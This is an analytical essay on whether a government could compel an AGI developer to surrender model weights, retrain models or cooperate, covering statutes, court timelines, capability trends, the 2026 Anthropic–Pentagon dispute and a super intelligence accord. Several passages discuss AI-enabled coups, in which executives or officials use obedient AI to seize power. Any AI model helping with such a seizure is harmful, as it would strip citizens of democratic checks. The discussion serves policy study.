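Someone who trusts the present system could argue like this:

1. The decisive demands, for the weights, a retrained model or control of the company, exceed what current statutes allow.
2. A court would say so in time.
3. The developer would resist.
4. The public would know.
5. The government would obey the ruling.

If all these claims held, a liberal democracy couldn't take AGI from an unwilling developer. Each claim has some support, but the developer needs four of the five to hold at once. It can do without public knowledge, because a firm can win in a sealed court. If the other four were each 80 percent likely and independent, they would all hold only 41 percent of the time. The true figure would be somewhat higher because they aren't independent, since a developer that expects to win quickly is more likely to fight.

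### Lawful demands may be enough

The first claim is probably right about the Defense Production Act. Orders to hand over model weights or retrain a model would both be hard to fit within its text, and the Act has not authorized outright requisition since 1953.

AGI makes this less comforting, because priority access alone could be decisive. Suppose one chip running such a model does an analyst's work around the clock. Then 10,000 chips would do the work of about 42,000 analysts on 40-hour weeks, more people than the FBI employs. The agency with the smuggling backlog could get those chips for 90 days with an ordinary rated order, without a copy of the file or a new legal theory. It would pay $64.8 million, the same as for today's chatbot.

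The developer would still have its usage policy and the refusals it trained into the model, so the dispute would be about those. The D.C. Circuit has already upheld one penalty for keeping them. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the majority resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favor because national security was involved. That case concerned what the Pentagon may refuse to buy. A court might defer less to the government if officials were ordering a firm to work, though the majority's reasoning doesn't guarantee that.

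Legislatures can also change the statutes. Congress widened the definition of a provider the year after a company won a case over it, and Britain's Parliament passed a law in an afternoon to take control of a steelworks.

### Eight months in court

Anthropic filed its two lawsuits on March 9, 2026. By then METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had published *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). It measures the longest task, by the time a skilled person needs, that a leading model completes half the time. METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and every 196 days or so if the series starts in 2019. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), gave 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. If one of those trends continued during the lawsuits, task length grew by these multiples:

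| Stage of the litigation | Days after filing | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4.2 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin blocks most of the measures | 17 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the other designation | 30 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Lin's final judgment | 171 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| D.C. Circuit's ruling | 200 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Rehearing request still undecided, November 20 | 256 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

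These numbers are rough. METR said in May that its tasks can't reliably measure models beyond about 16 hours, so nobody can say whether the trend held over the summer. Task length is also only one measure of capability. But even on the slowest trend, task length would have doubled before the appeals court ruled.

The facts of a dispute over an AI model go out of date faster than legal questions such as whether "allocate" can mean "alter". The Northern District of California's ruling concerned a memorandum from early March, and by August the government was already interested in the newer Mythos. An order that protects the model in dispute may therefore protect one the government no longer wants.

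So the second claim depends almost entirely on emergency relief, where the record is mixed. Within two weeks, two courts considered much the same events, and one stopped the government while the other let it continue. The government could take a copy of the weights within hours, so even relief within 17 days would come too late unless the developer could delay the handover.

Delay can also hurt the state. If a judge blocks access while the case runs, the government goes without the model during the same doublings, and a judge who hears that an enemy is catching up will be cautious about granting an injunction. The D.C. Circuit gave a similar reason in April, citing an active military conflict.

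### Would the developer resist, and would anyone know?

Anthropic is the best case for the third claim. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits it with having "resisted more forcefully than any major AI company has resisted any government", but notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude played no part, since the company acknowledges that the document doesn't govern military deployments. Anthropic's refusal didn't immediately end military use of Claude. Freedom Bunker, relaying a CNBC report, says the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. By November, Emil Michael was saying that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities".

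*Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls the refusal the most consequential decision Anthropic has made and leaves open whether new business will make up for the lost government revenue.

A developer of AGI might not want to resist. The state can offer it chips, electricity, legal immunity and protection from competitors in return for its cooperation. Singh and Reuel, in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, argue against treating states and AI companies as natural opponents, because each can strengthen the other as well as weaken it. That seems to describe most defense contractors better than the Anthropic dispute does. If the developer agrees, there is no lawsuit, because no one else could have brought one, including the people whose messages the agency reads.

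Officials publicized the 2026 dispute themselves. An approach to an AGI developer could stay secret, because the press and the public might not know the system exists. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is about this use of advanced models inside the company that built them. Staff who hold security clearances also risk prison if they tell reporters about classified work.

### Would the government obey?

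The evidence that the US government obeys courts is mixed. Truman returned the steel mills after the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1952. In 2026 the Pentagon lost in court under one statute and legally relied on the other. But in April 2025 a federal judge found probable cause to hold officials in contempt for failing to turn back deportation flights. An appeals panel threw out the finding four months later, so the officials faced no penalty for it.

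The government still seems unlikely to openly defy the Supreme Court over a company's weights. It is more likely to obey only in part. For example, an agency could delete a copied model, as a judge had ordered, but keep another model that it had trained with the copy.

### What AGI changes

Higher stakes make judges more cautious about overruling the government. Lin accepted that the government "is certainly owed deference on weighty issues of national security", but ruled against it because she found that its stated reasons weren't the real ones. With AGI, the real reasons would be weighty enough to earn that deference. Developers supply some of those reasons themselves when they warn about catastrophic misuse. When Trump signed the September accord, he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's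 complaint that the D.C. Circuit has already given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. That phrase overstates the secretary's power, since the statute requires written findings, though judges defer to the secretary on them.

**Fewer firms could do the work.** If only one or two developers had AGI, an agency that one of them refused would have no other firm to hire, so competition would no longer protect the developer from compulsion.

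**Staff would matter less.** The risk that engineers will quit obstructs a takeover only while the state needs them. If retraining a model takes 200 skilled people today and AGI lets five do it, the agency has to find only five. The government would also depend less on its own staff. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a dictator would no longer need a coalition of supporters to administer the state if AI obedient to him could do it.

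With fewer people in a position to refuse, more would depend on what the model itself refuses to do. This makes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon more important than it looked. A limit trained into a model could partly replace the check that a reluctant official provides now. But whoever trains the model also decides which orders it will refuse, and a government has fair grounds to object if that is a company.

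**Officials could use several powers together.** Suppose the agency with the backlog wants the developer to drop its surveillance clause, and the developer refuses. The Commerce Department sends a letter requiring a license for every foreign user, so the developer locks out its customers abroad and some of its own engineers. The Pentagon then places a DX-rated order for the chips this leaves idle, and an official mentions the supply chain statute. Commerce offers to withdraw its letter if the company changes its policy and lets cleared officials work in its offices. The company agrees within a week of receiving the letter.

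Every step resembles something officials did or threatened in 2026, or do routinely. Nobody ordered the developer to drop the clause, so a judge has no such order to strike down. The developer could challenge the letter, but Congress exempted export controls from most judicial review. Some researchers call this gradual process *soft nationalization*, because the government ends up with much of the control that ownership would bring. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that the word nationalization "can obscure as much as it clarifies", which is fair, since the company in this example would still have its own board and share price.

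### Cooperation without an order

On September 29, 2026, Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promises internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the auditors' reports. The signatories also thought it might make sense to turn these steps into law one day. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

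The accord doesn't require companies to work for the state, give it access or keep silent, so it isn't compelled assistance. Signing also seems to have been voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who came to the White House and didn't sign, apparently without consequences. Anthropic may have been under more pressure, because Amodei signed four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation. But the company favors outside checks anyway, so his signature is weak evidence of coercion.

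The Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body, is harder to classify. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump created it on October 4 under Clayton, who as intelligence director was also one of the two officials in charge of Section 702 directives. Its three vice chairs include Emil Michael, and Hegseth is a member, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It has 120 days to report on questions including whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the force has no lasting strategy backed by Congress.

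Clayton hasn't waited for the report. After Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during testing, he said that "we immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organizations and patch their systems. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, which quotes him, mentions no law that he relied on. The instruction was reasonable, and a decent company would have done the work unprompted, but a body with no statute of its own was still telling a developer what work to do.

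The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by former NSA chief AI officer Vinh Nguyen, argues that self-regulation can work if the government is closely involved. That is probably true of security, where the government knows things that companies don't. Close involvement also means regular private contact between developers and the officials most likely to want something from them.

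**Equity stakes** would let the state influence a developer without issuing an order. In August 2025 the U.S. government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already awarded, two weeks after Trump had called for the chief executive to resign. That June it had also obtained a *golden share* in U.S. Steel, which carries a veto over certain decisions, as a condition of a Japanese takeover. *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, from the free-market think tank R Street, claims that government ownership of transformative technology firms "reliably produces stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline". "Reliably" is too strong, since Taiwan's government was the largest founding investor in TSMC, now the leading maker of advanced chips. The more relevant problem is that a shareholder can use its veto without any finding about national defense. But a government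 that owns a tenth of a developer also loses money if it blacklists the company.

**Security vetting** gives officials some say over who runs a developer that depends on classified work, because the government vets senior managers before it clears a company. Judges review these decisions very little, since the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance. Vetting still has a good purpose. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing American companies' weights.

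### Does consent under threat differ from an order?

The law treats a government's threat to take its business elsewhere very differently from a legal order. A company can escape a contract signed under duress only if the other side made an improper threat that left it no reasonable alternative, and a customer's threat to shop elsewhere isn't improper. Constitutional law offers slightly more protection. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups to adopt an official policy opposing prostitution to receive money for fighting AIDS, because the government may not use its funding to dictate what people profess. To use that protection, a company would have to be willing to sue a government it had just signed a contract with.

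Coerced consent is worse than an order for the limits discussed here. An order names a statute in writing, so a judge can compare the two. When a company is pressured into a contract instead, no statute has to authorize the contract, it doesn't have to meet any standard, and the customers it affects usually can't challenge it. A contract can still be better than an order for the company, which gets to bargain, as OpenAI did over its red lines, and can usually leave when the contract ends.

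One way to tell voluntary from compelled assistance is to ask what a company would lose by refusing, beyond the sale. Microsoft seems to have had nothing else to lose by refusing the accord. In June, Commerce lifted its export letter to Anthropic in return for security work and could reimpose it, so Anthropic would have lost its two newest models by refusing. The June agreement was therefore compelled assistance in substance, though not in form.

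### The case for state authority

The discussion so far has treated the state as the danger, but effective limits on the state could also be dangerous if they left a decisive technology with an unelected company.

A developer with AGI could have capabilities in intelligence analysis and cyberweapons that only states have had, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* points out that it would have them without a state's democratic checks. The paper describes an executive who gives himself and a few trusted researchers unrestricted use of the newest system, then uses it to consolidate power. Davidson and colleagues list leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup with AI. Voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president, and his customers can't protect themselves by leaving if he no longer needs them.

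Even a well-meaning company would be privately making decisions that affect the public. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) raises the concern that armed forces could lose options when a vendor changes a policy, updates a model or withdraws a service. Its title suggests the remedy of building military systems so that the model can be replaced.

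Historical precedent also favors the state. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments have taken authority over the national security uses of every dual-use technology that changed the balance of state power, whoever invented it. The state may also have limited time to act. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists developments that could make AI impossible for governments to restrain, including the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Because the point of no return may pass unnoticed, he wants governments to secure their options now.

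This is a strong case that supporters of corporate refusal should be able to answer. Much of it, though, supports a power to inspect and restrain developers. Barnett wants governments to be able to stop AI development, which doesn't require the power to order a version of a model that will profile people. The historical argument is about control over strategic uses, which Congress could exercise through legislation. The danger of a coup also remains if the government takes control of the model, because heads of state are on the same list.

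The argument for compelled *supply* has to rest on defense. If a hostile government had AGI and an American company refused to let the U.S. military use an equivalent system, very few voters would accept that the company's usage policy should decide the question. Priority orders already cover most of that emergency, so the remaining dispute is about limits.

### Congress, or a state-led project

Rozenshtein would have Congress settle the limits, which seems right in principle, but new legislation would be hard to pass. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but four votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate filibuster and well short of the 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate needed to override a veto. Wiblin thinks measures with support in both parties, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory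 reporting of incidents to Congress, could still pass, perhaps attached to bills the president has to sign. Amodei has his own five-part plan for legislation, according to Zvi's early December newsletter, *AI #197*.

Developers who ask for a modern statute may end up with less protection. An official who wants the weights today has to stretch a law written for copper. A new statute could grant the power outright, and British experience suggests that judges would then consider only whether its use was proportionate. A good statute would have to give developers something in return. The most useful protection would be a hearing before any copy of the weights leaves the developer, because a hearing, unlike other remedies, would be no use afterward.

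Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes much further in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks it absurd that a start-up should develop superintelligence and expects the US government to be running the project by about 2027 or 2028. He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than a seizure by force, with cloud companies and AI developers more or less "voluntarily" joining a national effort (the quotation marks are his). He wants protection against Chinese spies, and he prefers a chain of command, courts and a constitution to the judgment of one chief executive.

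He is probably right that a government could guard the weights better. But his trust in the chain of command is harder to share after Anthropic's dispute with the government, and a state project would remove the outside party that took that dispute to court. Davidson and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, with several independent suppliers for critical systems, frontier models shared among several stakeholders, and audits for secret loyalties.

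The two could be combined if Congress set the terms first. The atomic bomb is the precedent for setting them afterwards. The army built it in secret, and a year after Hiroshima Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which moved the program to a civilian commission overseen by a joint committee of Congress.
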